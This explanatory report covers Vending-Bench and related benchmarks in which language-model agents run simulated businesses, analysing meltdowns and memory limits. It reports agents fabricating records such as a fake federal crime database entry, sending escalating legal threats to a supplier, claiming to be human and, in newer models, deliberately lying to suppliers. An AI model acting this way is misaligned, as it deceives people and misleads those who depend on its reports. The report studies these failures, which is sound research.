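# Fabrication and breakdown in language-model agents that run simulated businesses, and how both were reduced

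## What is a long-running business simulation?

A long-running business simulation is a test in which an artificial intelligence (AI) program runs a small imaginary company for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and writing email without help. The best known is Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs released in February 2025. In its first runs, the programs lost track of deliveries and money, and some gave up on the business. One wrote to the FBI to report its own daily fee as a cybercrime. Newer programs do far better. On a revised version of the test, Vending-Bench 2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Three other new models in the same comparison told suppliers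 falsehoods, some of them deliberate. Andon Labs has also had AI programs run real shops. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes two. One is a vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic, whose program lost money at first and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The other is a San Francisco store where a newer program, Luna, manages two human employees. Petersson said in a 2026 conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, that the store was doing poorly.

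### How an agent works

Each of these programs is built around a language model, which is software trained on text to continue whatever text it is given. Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model can only produce text, so to run a business it needs other software that turns some of that text into actions. Researchers call the model and this software together an agent.

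An agent works in a loop. The software gives the model a text containing its instructions, a list of the tools it may use and a record of recent events. The model then writes a message. If the message contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the model the updated text. For example, if the model calls a tool that checks the bank balance, the software looks up the figure and adds a line such as "$412". If the model only writes "I will now check the balance", the software adds that sentence to the record but doesn't check the balance. In Vending-Bench, the software answers this kind of message with a stock instruction to carry on using the tools. Petersson said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview with both founders, that the simulation gave the agent no option to stop.

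A model carries no memory of the business from one message to the next. It relies on its training and the text in front of it, and that text has a maximum length, the context window. Once the record outgrows the window, some of it has to be removed, and Vending-Bench removes the oldest messages first. If an order was in a removed message, the model can't consider it in its next decision unless the agent wrote it down somewhere.

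Agents therefore get tools for saving notes outside the window and reading them back. *YC-Bench* (2026) tests an agent that runs a simulated start-up for a year and sees only the last 20 turns of its history. Some of its clients try to exploit it. If the agent does not note which ones, it makes the same mistake again once the first bad deal has left the window.

A model's scaffold is the set of instructions, tools, notes and reminders around it. A run is one complete attempt at the business, and its trace is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Andon Labs used the same plain scaffold for every model. The founders told Latent Space that they wanted to test the model rather than a particular scaffold, though they admitted that long instructions might suit one model better than another for reasons no human would notice.

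### Running the vending machine

The agent in Vending-Bench starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the spot where its machine stands. Without any sales, the $500 would cover this fee for 250 days. The agent goes bankrupt only after it fails to pay for ten days in a row.

To earn money, the agent has to work out what people buy from vending machines, use a search tool to find a wholesaler, and email it an order with a delivery address and an account number. A second language model simulates the wholesaler by writing its replies, using product information from the web. The agent receives a confirmation email with an expected arrival date, then another email once the goods have reached its storage.

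Backlund and Petersson gave the physical work of moving goods from storage into the machine to a sub-agent, a second agent that stands in for a human worker. The main agent writes instructions to it in ordinary language. The sub-agent has its own tools for stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting cash, and it reports back on what it did. The main agent therefore never sees the machine directly and has to ask the sub-agent about it and interpret the answer. Tool calls use up simulated minutes or hours, and one tool skips ahead to the next morning, when the main agent gets the latest sales and any new email.

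The context window holds the last 30,000 tokens, or about 22,500 words. For anything older the agent has three kinds of notes:

- a scratchpad, which holds free text;
- a key-value store, where the agent files a fact under a label and gets it back by giving the same label;
- a vector database, which searches stored passages for those closest in meaning to a query.

The agent does not have to use them. The one person who tried the simulation for comparison did use them, and wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers in the scratchpad.

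The software stops a run of the vending machine simulation after 2,000 messages, by which point the model has processed about 25 million tokens. Nearly all of this is re-reading. The model writes roughly half of the messages, and before each one it reads its whole context window again. A thousand readings of up to 30,000 tokens come to at most 30 million.

Backlund and Petersson also tried other settings on one small model, GPT-4o mini, with five runs for each. A starting balance of $100 significantly reduced the number of items sold, because the fee left the agent little time to place a first order. A balance of $2,500 helped slightly, if at all; the runs varied too much to tell. When they raised the fee to $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales. Without that cost, the agent seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day.

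### How the simulated customers buy

The simulation uses a formula to determine how much customers buy. A language model assigns three numbers to each product, and the simulation stores them for the rest of the run. The reference price is the product's normal price. Base sales are the units that would sell in a day at that price. Price elasticity measures how strongly sales respond when the agent charges a different price. The agent can't see these numbers and has to infer them from its sales.

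The first step adjusts base sales for price:

sales after price = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price)

In an invented example, a can of soda has base sales of 6, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20% above the reference price, expected sales change by 20% × −1.5 = −30%, from 6 cans to 4.2.

Next the simulation multiplies this figure by factors for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine. A good range of products raises sales, and an overcrowded machine lowers them. If a Saturday in a busy month counts for 1.2, hot weather for 1.1 and a slightly overcrowded machine for 0.9 (also invented numbers), the 4.2 cans become about 5.0. Finally the simulation adds random noise, rounds to a whole number and limits sales to the stock available, so a machine with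 three cans left can sell at most three.

Even in this small model, the agent has to judge what price to charge. Suppose each can costs it $1.00. Before the other factors, it would earn $6.00 a day by charging $2.00 and $5.88 by charging $2.40. The best price is about $2.17, for a daily profit of roughly $6.13. An agent could find this price by changing what it charges, waiting a week and comparing the results. Each step is easy, but the method works only if the agent still has access to last week's price and sales.

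### Why such an easy business?

Vending-Bench scores an agent by its net worth, which is its cash, including coins still in the machine, plus its unsold stock at the price it paid. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* instead uses the agent's bank balance after one simulated year. An agent that buys $300 of snacks on the final day therefore lowers its score by $300 under the new rule but not under the old one. Both scores are in dollars, partly because a dollar score has no upper limit. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that on a test marked out of 100, the leading models soon bunch together near the top, where the gap between 92 and 93 may come from errors in the test itself.

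Petersson recalled that when the two founders began planning the test in 2024, most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) were single questions and answers. The founders expected models to take on very long tasks one day and wanted a way to measure that. Whole businesses seemed out of reach, so they looked for what Backlund described as probably the simplest business possible and chose a vending machine.

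The simplicity of the tasks helps to identify why agents fail. Models of early 2025 could already write a polite order, compare two prices or subtract a fee from a balance. If an agent orders stock competently in its second week but cannot in its twelfth, the difficulty of ordering stock does not explain the change. The agent has lost long-term coherence, the ability to keep acting sensibly towards one goal, on a correct picture of events, over a very long task. The human comparison supports this reading, although it rests on one person and one attempt. That person ran the business without trouble and thought bankruptcy very unlikely even over many repeated attempts, whereas every model went bankrupt in some of its runs.

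A low score alone does not prove incoherence, though. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human did but made little money because it priced them too low, which a coherent agent could also do. A breakdown is visible only in the trace, as a stretch of a run in which the agent stops pursuing the business and does not soon recover. Andon Labs calls this a meltdown. Another reason Backlund and Petersson measured profit is that many scenarios of dangerous AI require a system that can acquire capital.

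Several tests have built on this design. *AutoVend* (2026), itself a vending simulation, lists others that cover a supermarket, single online stores and a group of online stores with a shared warehouse. It observes that these tests differ from ordinary shopping or customer-service tests because a seller's decisions keep affecting stock and cash long after the agent makes them.

Some of the successors to Vending-Bench differ from it on what a good simulation needs. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) objects to using a language model to generate suppliers' replies, because random variation in the replies can make two runs of the same agent diverge. Its own suppliers follow fixed rules when they set a price or accept an offer, and a language model only puts the decision into words. The objection matters most when two models have similar scores, and much less when an agent has stopped trading altogether,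 since an unlucky quote from a wholesaler hardly explains that.

*MerchantBench* (2026) raises a different objection, that length alone proves little if the products and the demand for them never change, because an agent could settle on one routine and repeat it. Its simulated online shop draws on 98,843 real product records, limits what the agent can see, and adds supplier disruptions and orders whose outcomes arrive late. The objection is fair when an agent scores well. But if an agent cannot keep up a routine even in an unchanging simulation where one would be enough, the simplicity of the setting makes the failure more telling.

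### Mistakes, fabricated reports and lies

Agents in these simulations write thousands of sentences about their own business, and some are false. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces with no sign that it had the correct information. It may read exactly like a true statement, since the model produces both in the same way. A fabricated report is an account of work, results or records that do not exist, such as a summary of a stock count that nobody carried out. The term applies to such an account whatever its cause, so a fabricated report may be a hallucination or a lie.

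Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window when the model wrote it, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. For example, an agent that pays $1.40 for a soda might email a rival supplier that it pays $1.10. If the invoice left the context window weeks ago and the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, this counts as a mistake. If the invoice is still there, or the model has just reasoned that a lower figure would get it a better deal, the same email counts as a lie.

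The distinction affects how one would address the problem. Better notes might prevent the mistake, but an agent that lies to get a discount could use the same notes to lie more consistently. The rule can also misclassify some cases. A model can overlook or misread a figure that is in its window, and the result would still count as a lie under the first half of the rule. An agent may also quote a wrong price without looking up the right one, which is saved in its notes one tool call away, and this counts only as a mistake.

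## What went wrong in the first simulated vending businesses?

In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson had nine language models each run a simulated vending machine business five times. One person also ran it for five hours through a chat window, with the same tools as the models and no earlier knowledge of the task. All nine models are now obsolete. In 2026, Backlund and Petersson told Latent Space that newer models get through the full simulated year every time.

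### The scores

The Claude models in the table come from Anthropic, the GPT models and o3-mini from OpenAI, and the Gemini models from Google. Every business started with $500, so any lower figure is a loss.

| | Mean net worth | Worst net worth | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67 (end of session) |
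| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 25 |

Every model lost money in its worst run, and four of the nine lost money on average. Sonnet made a comfortable profit on average, but only three of its five runs increased its net worth. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three successful runs averaged about $3,370. o3-mini earned much less but made a gain in four of its five runs.

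Little of this profit was money in the bank. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, a Sonnet run, ended with a bank balance above $500. The rest of the net worth was unsold stock or coins still in the machine. Vending-Bench 2 scores runs by bank balance. By that measure, nine of the ten runs would have shown no gain, though agents scored that way might have bought less stock.

Five runs are also too few to rank models that vary this much. Gemini 1.5 Flash is above the $500 line only because of one good run; in the other four it failed within days and sold nothing. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst scores are identical to the cent, so its row probably reflects only one run. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Petersson said that Andon Labs had since started sorting its leaderboard by each model's worst run, because how often a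 model fails very badly is more informative.

By that measure the human came first in the original results, but the comparison favours the human, who made only one attempt, while each model made five and so had more chances to fail. The human's total, however, is low partly because the session was short. The human was still selling when it ended on day 67, and had gained $344.05, or a little over $5 a day. Judging by when its sales stopped, o3-mini's runs lasted roughly 107 days on average, so its larger total works out at less than $4 a day. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, raised the same problem about a later model. Petersson agreed that income per day might be the more interesting figure, since nobody tells the models that a run ends after 2,000 messages.

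The human used ordinary methods, haggling over prices, stocking a wide variety of goods to find out what sold, and searching the web for past sales figures. Sonnet was plainly capable of running the business. In its best run, it identified a rise in weekend sales that the human missed. In one email from that run, it ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each, correctly calculated the total as $117, and stated that it had 46 cans left and sold six or seven a day, with peaks of eight to ten at weekends.

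### The misread delivery date

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe began with one small mistake about a delivery. It happened like this:

1. The agent emails an order to a supplier, who replies with a confirmation and an expected arrival date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes that the goods have come. In the simulation they may not arrive until later in the day.
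3. The agent tells its sub-agent, the stand-in for a human worker, to put the goods in the machine.
4. The sub-agent finds no such goods in storage and reports an error.
5. The agent concludes that something has gone badly wrong, and sets about solving a problem that doesn't exist.

A person in this position would wait for the email saying the goods had arrived, or check storage again that evening. The agent could do either, because it had a tool for checking storage and another for skipping to the next morning.

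Confusing an expected delivery date with an actual delivery is an easy mistake. The damage came at the fifth step, when the agent kept its assumption even though the sub-agent's error was good evidence that the goods had not arrived yet. The agent looked for another explanation, such as a broken system or a dishonest supplier, and then used it to interpret later events. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern as a general type of failure called a false assumption. An agent commits to a premise early, reuses it over many steps, and treats new results as confirmation when they should have prompted a check, so its reasoning stays consistent but moves further from the facts.

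*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also classifies agents' errors. It uses "unchecked state" for assuming something about the environment without checking it, and "hallucinated state" for believing a result that the observations do not support. In the vending runs, the first error led to the second. The agent assumed one morning, without checking, that a delivery had arrived, and by the end of the week it was writing about a theft.

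Backlund and Petersson say that runs usually fail this way but do not count how many did. They printed excerpts from only a few traces, and chose Haiku's as the clearest and most worrisome. Such excerpts can show that a failure happens but not how often. In his 2026 talk, Petersson made the same point about an incident at a radio station run by an agent. Earlier work had only described meltdowns in words, but *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes detecting them automatically by measuring how disordered an agent's recent sequence of tool calls has become. It describes a meltdown as a change from behaviour that is wrong but coherent to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results.

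### Claude 3.5 Sonnet reports its fee to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run began to go wrong when it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also misread the bankruptcy rule as ending the run after ten days without a sale, rather than after ten days of unpaid fees. It therefore concluded that a fault was keeping it from meeting a deadline.

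By message 190, the agent was searching the web for emergency contacts at a vending machine company. It looked for a support team and then wrote to an executive team about a "critical system failure", but neither team existed. At message 245, it sent a notice that the business was closing.

Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the model wanted to give up and keep its remaining money. Closing might have been sensible for a failing business, but the founders had not built a way to do it, so the simulation kept charging $2 a day for the machine's location. Sonnet treated the fee as unauthorized rather than concluding that its closure notice had not taken effect. It complained to "all departments", and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an automated cyber financial crime. It got no reply because the founders had not simulated the FBI.

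Sonnet then stopped using its tools, and the software kept sending its standard reminder to continue. Sonnet answered one by declaring that the business was dead and that its assets now belonged to the FBI. Twenty messages later it answered another with a fabricated entry from a federal crime database, which listed a nonexistent active investigation and cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later it announced, in the name of the laws of physics, that the business was "metaphysically impossible". At message 471 it wrote a stage direction describing its own silence. The trace ends about 600 messages later with an empty reply.

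The imitation database entry lists $24 in stolen funds, $476 still under attack and a daily theft of $2. These amounts are correct, since the business had started with $500 and paid twelve fees of $2, but Sonnet had lost track of what the money was for. The business was not in danger, because $476 would have paid for the location for another 238 days at $2 a day.

Sonnet's worst final score is also $476, which suggests that the balance did not change after that message. Simulated time moves forward only when an agent uses a tool, so by refusing to act, Sonnet had probably stopped the charges it was complaining about.

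The simulation may have been partly at fault for this episode. A real landlord would have answered a notice of closure, and a real police officer would presumably have explained that charging rent is not a cybercrime. Petersson also accepted, in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that the repeated reminder may have contributed by creating "some kind of weird dynamic". He did not think this excused the models. He argued that if an agent breaks down because of a repeated sentence, that is useful information about how far it is from being a powerful agent. The reminder cannot explain how the episode began, because it is sent only when the model makes no tool calls, and Sonnet had closed the business and written to the FBI through proper tool calls.

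A second short run by Sonnet went wrong less dramatically. Its sales were poor because it had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get an employer identification number (a US tax number for businesses) and arranged meetings with vendors about other business models. These are reasonable things for a business owner to do, but they would not have got the machine stocked.

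### Claude 3.5 Haiku gives its supplier one second to pay

Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, placed a $272.50 order with a simulated supplier named Adrian Everett. Everett shipped the order, but Haiku checked storage once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that he had taken the money and sent nothing.

Haiku then wrote to him every day. Its first messages gave him 30 days before it would take legal action. The deadlines became shorter and shorter, until it sent a final notice that allowed him one second to restore its finances in full or face "total legal destruction". (The paper prints this email twice, once as message 1,460 and once as message 1,081, so its exact place in the run is uncertain.)

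The email contains an itemized claim:

- $272.50 as a refund for the missing products;
- $154 for daily location fees;
- $30,500 for the destruction of the business.

Haiku's total of $30,926.50 is arithmetically correct, as is the $154, which covers 77 days at $2 each. Much later in the run, when its count had reached 124 days, Haiku demanded $54,520.50. That total is also correct if it consists of the refund, 124 days of fees and a round $54,000 for the business. But the amounts Haiku claimed for destruction had no basis in anything that had happened.

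Haiku's claim looked more careful than it was because the addition and the number of days were correct. The error could be found only by checking whether the goods were in storage, which Haiku never went back to do. In other cases, the figures themselves were wrong. After the same confusion about a delivery, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting balance. It could have corrected this by calling the tool that checks the balance.

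As the run went on, Haiku began sending its legal plans to the sub-agent, asking for a small claims court filing, a press release and a social media campaign. Its language escalated from "total nuclear" to "total quantum nuclear". The sub-agent could have put the goods on sale, but it had no way to file a lawsuit.

By then the business was out of cash, although the goods it might have sold to earn the money back had arrived months before. The order and 124 days of fees came to $520.50, slightly more than the $500 it had started with.

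### o3-mini describes its tool calls without making them

The worst run by o3-mini also started with goods still in transit. The agent spent some time trying to reach someone who could fix the problem. It then stopped writing tool calls in the required format and wrote ordinary sentences about them instead, a change that had nothing to do with deliveries.

At message 758, for instance, o3-mini wrote that it would advance the simulation to the next day and named the correct tool, but the day did not advance. The software sent its reminder, and the model replied with nearly the same sentence. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run reached its limit. Half of those messages were reminders, so the model made the same mistake about 650 times.

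This failure is easier to explain than the letters to the FBI. A language model continues the text it is given, and each exchange added another example of o3-mini answering the reminder with a sentence, which made it more likely to do so again. *UltraHorizon* (2025) describes a similar tendency, called in-context locking, in which an agent gets stuck in an early pattern or assumption and has no mechanism for breaking out of it. The paper's evidence supports this explanation of o3-mini's behaviour but doesn't prove it, because it comes from a different model, GLM-4.5, whose choice of words became steadily more predictable over most of a long task.

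The reminder told o3-mini to continue by using its tools, but the model may well have been treating its messages as tool calls already. A few lines of software could have added that its last message had failed to call a tool. This would have given the model a reason to write something different and might have ended the loop, though nobody tried it on this run.

o3-mini's failure is also a reason to be careful with any single measure of breakdown. Its sentences were calm, grammatical and sensible, and a person reading one of them alone would think the agent was working. A detector that looks for disorder in the sequence of tool calls would have had no calls to examine.

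### Gemini 2.0 Flash despairs and recovers

Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and stopped doing anything useful. The software kept reminding it to continue over more than 700 messages. At message 970, it begged for something else to do and suggested looking for cat videos or writing a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. In its next reply, it asked whether it was only a collection of algorithms in a digital prison.

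Gemini then began to tell a story about itself in the third person. In the story, a listless agent learns that an email has arrived. It assumes the email is another shipping notice for products it cannot reach, but opens its inbox anyway because it has nothing to lose. At message 1,081, the agent rereads an earlier email and notices that it was sent after the failed attempt to stock the machine. The goods might have arrived only after that attempt, so a second attempt might work. Gemini asked the sub-agent to restock the machine, the sub-agent did so, and sales resumed.

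Gemini recovered by comparing the time of the delivery with the time of the error, which Sonnet and Haiku had not done. The information was in an email it had already opened. It is less clear why it looked again at that point. The change of style may have helped, since a story about a discouraged agent leaves room for a turn in the plot, unlike a string of messages declaring the business dead, but this is a guess from one trace. Backlund and Petersson report that some other runs also recovered after derailing, but that this was rare.

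### Does a "stressed" model feel anything?

Backlund and Petersson write that Sonnet became "stressed", in quotation marks, and that Gemini fell into despair. In the later interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson said that all the Anthropic models were very emotional and that the Gemini models "just kind of got depressed". These words describe the text the models wrote and help distinguish one trace from another. They do not explain the failure, because the models made the same mistake about deliveries whatever tone they took afterwards.

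The tone seems to depend a good deal on how a company trains its model. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models questions, including unsolvable number puzzles, and rejected every answer over several turns. Another model rated the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with the largest Gemma model tested scored 5 or more. Gemini models, which Google also makes, harshly criticized themselves too. Models from other families almost never scored 5 or more. The researchers also compared three families before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. All three produced similar amounts of distressed language before this training, which increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

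These tests resemble the vending runs, where a model also met one failure after another and received the same short prompt each time. The similarity makes Gemini 2.0 Flash's despair seem less unusual. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Claude model that Soligo and colleagues tested, hardly went beyond "ugh" and "argh", so the outbursts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku are no guide to how later Claude models behave.

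The emails alone don't show whether anything inside the model corresponds to their language. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotion concepts such as desperation, which influence what the model writes. They call these "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels them. A commentary on their work, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), questions what it means to call an emotion functional and compares the claim with what is known about emotions in living things. Neither work covers the models in the 2025 vending runs, so nobody can infer from the traces of those runs that Sonnet was under stress in any sense beyond the wording of its emails.

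### Failures without a crisis

Other runs lost money, or made less than they could have, without any threats or despair. GPT-4o is the clearest example in the scores. It sold at least 108 items in every run and 258 on average, but its sales stopped about halfway through its runs, and it ended with an average of $335.46, about a third less than it started with. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro used email less than the other leading models did. Email was the only way to order stock, so an agent that didn't email its suppliers would eventually run out of items to sell.

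Even the most successful run had a fault of this sort. When the machine ran low, Sonnet often ordered new products when it could have restocked it from storage, and its stored inventory grew during the run. This did not lower its ranking, because the score counted unsold stock at its purchase price. In a real business, the extra stock would have tied up cash, and some of the snacks would have gone stale.

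At the end of each simulated day, Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad, covering the items sold, the state of the stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but it never opened these notes again. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped anyway, because it organized the day's facts and left them in the recent text for the model to use. That benefit would last only until the summary left the context window. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that models generally added to the scratchpad without going back to look anything up.

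The models also differed in how closely they checked delegated work. After a restocking trip, Sonnet regularly asked the sub-agent what it had done, while most of the others gave an instruction and didn't follow up. An agent that doesn't ask has to assume that the shelves are full, which is the same kind of unchecked belief as assuming that a delivery has arrived.

All the models used fewer tools per day as time went on, with a large drop after about 120 simulated days. Part of the drop came from averaging in runs that had already ended, but the agents still running also became less active. For long periods, o3-mini did little except wait for the next day, without restocking the machine or writing to any supplier. Its net worth began to fall around day 150, as it kept paying $2 a day for a machine that was selling nothing.

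## Did the agents fail because they ran out of memory?

Memory is an obvious possible cause of the first vending agents' decline, since each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. An agent might forget a message it needs once that message leaves the context window, or it might be overloaded because the window holds more text than the model can use well. A larger window would reduce forgetting but make overload worse.

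Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. They compared when the agents' context windows filled with when sales stopped, which gave evidence mainly against overload. They also tried context windows of different sizes, and those results are evidence mainly against forgetting.

### When the window filled

For each model, Backlund and Petersson published the average day on which the window became full and the average day on which sales stopped.

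| | Window full (day) | Sales stopped (day) | Difference (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled. Its input stayed the same length during that time, so a growing input can't explain why it failed when it did. The models could accept inputs of 100,000 to 2 million tokens, far more than they ever received in the simulation.

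The same gap is weak evidence on whether forgetting caused the failures. An agent loses nothing until its window is full, so one that relies on a supplier's address from its first week would get into trouble only after that. If forgetting were the cause, sales would stop some time after the window filled, as they did for seven of the nine models. Haiku is a better counterexample because it stopped selling on day 8, on average, and filled its window on day 32. In a typical run, it had probably lost nothing when it went wrong.

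Backlund and Petersson also found a correlation of 0.167 between the two dates across the nine models. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The researchers took the low figure as evidence that growing input alone could not explain the decline.

Backlund and Petersson's table does give a correlation of 0.167, but that figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose row probably describes only one run. Without that model, the correlation across the other eight is about 0.81. Leaving out Gemini 1.5 Flash as well, because its dates are so early, raises it to about 0.84. The last two figures are this report's own calculations and use only the averages in the table.

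The correlation of 0.81 between the day an agent's window filled and the day it stopped selling doesn't show that a full window stops sales, because models get through simulated days at different speeds. Suppose two agents each fill their windows after 200 messages and stop selling after 400, for reasons unrelated to memory. One uses 4 messages a day, so its dates are day 50 and day 100. The other uses 20 messages a day, so its dates are day 10 and day 20. The two dates rise together only because both depend on the agent's pace. A better test would use the number of messages in each run and check whether the agent had needed something the software had deleted.

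### What happened with larger windows

Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, running each size five times. It did worst with 60,000. If forgetting had been the main problem, the largest window should have helped. The agents with smaller windows did not compensate by taking more notes, since agents used the memory tools about equally at all three sizes. Performance also declined over time with the 10,000-token window, where the model was least likely to be overloaded by too much text.

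Five runs of one small model are weak evidence when runs vary so much, but newer models give a similar result. In *YC-Bench*, the simulated start-up where the agent normally sees its last 20 turns, four models each had three runs at each window size (20, 30, 40 and 50 turns). With 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini ended with 123% more money and Gemini 3 Flash with 27% more, so forgetting had probably hurt their results. Above 30 turns, their results fell sharply. GPT-5.4 did best with 20 turns. With 30, it gave fewer commands per turn and completed over 60% less work, because it never learned to accept, assign and start a task in one step.

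Agents still lose parts of their history even though context windows have grown. *E-Commerce Bench* simulates a year of running online stores and gives agents a window of 128,000 tokens. Over 90 runs, the software still had to clear out old messages 1,495 times. In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 lost about four windows' worth of history and GPT-5.5 lost 28. Of 2,180 catalogue and supplier queries, 746 repeated an earlier one from the same run. The repeats did little damage because they took up only 83 simulated minutes per run, out of 219,000.

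Forgetting old prices may have mattered more. When agents bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting a better price as the year went on. The message with the old price might have left the context window, the agent might have failed to save the price, or it might have had the price and not used it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't establish that forgetting was the cause.

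### Why a long input is harder to use

A long input can reduce a model's accuracy even when the model has not lost any information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the beginning of an input, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. They separately checked whether the model could recite the facts word for word.

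At 30,000 tokens, the size of the vending agents' context window, the small model Llama 3.1 8B recited everything correctly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank spaces did not remove the problem. The researchers also blocked two small models from processing the filler at all, which left only the distance between the facts and the question. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 percentage points on every task.

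The facts in this experiment were also in a favourable position, since earlier research had found that models use information near either end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle. In a vending run, an email about a delivery arrives at the end of the window and moves towards the middle as new messages come in, so the model may use it less reliably even before the software deletes it.

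Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o's score fell by 7 points on school mathematics, 3.1 points on programming and 1 point on multiple-choice questions, and did not fall on adding three numbers from a list. GPT-4o was also one of the models that ran the vending business. A loss of a few points of accuracy on each decision seems too small to end a business by itself, but it could do much more damage if each mistake made the next one more likely.

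### Errors that lead to more errors

In the interview with Latent Space, one of the hosts suggested that Sonnet wrote to the FBI less because the record was long than because it was full of failed attempts to close the business.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this idea on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All except the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this part of the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake.

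The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers, choosing what share of them would be wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. This separates the effect of a long record from the effect of a bad one:

- When all the earlier answers were correct, small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the beginning. The length of the record had harmed them.
- When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at the same turn fell further. The length had not changed, so the errors themselves must have caused the extra loss.
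- Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that the likeliest continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

They also found that Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it saw fewer of its recent turns. This may explain why GPT-4o mini did worst with the largest window, since 60,000 tokens keep more old mistakes in view than 10,000 do, but nobody has tested that on the vending traces. Showing the model fewer turns also suits adding better than running a shop, because a shopkeeper may need an invoice from last month, while someone keeping a running total needs only the latest total.

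Similar failures occur in real agent tasks, though the evidence is less precise. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that another group had already annotated, from three other agent tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures resembled self-conditioning in GAIA (general research questions), 33% in WebShop (shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text). They note that deciding which steps are correct is subjective.

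#### Does reasoning before answering solve the problem?

Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models that do this kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. In their reasoning, these models did not refer to their earlier answers. Their accuracy may have held because their training rewards reaching the right result, or because the software removed old reasoning from the record.

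Later work shows that this protection is incomplete. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on difficult problems, giving them one or two incorrect solutions and telling them to check each one before writing their own. Performance usually fell by 10–20%. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1% on that set, but from 87.5% to 81.7% on another. Most models still performed worse than normal when told outright that a solution was wrong.

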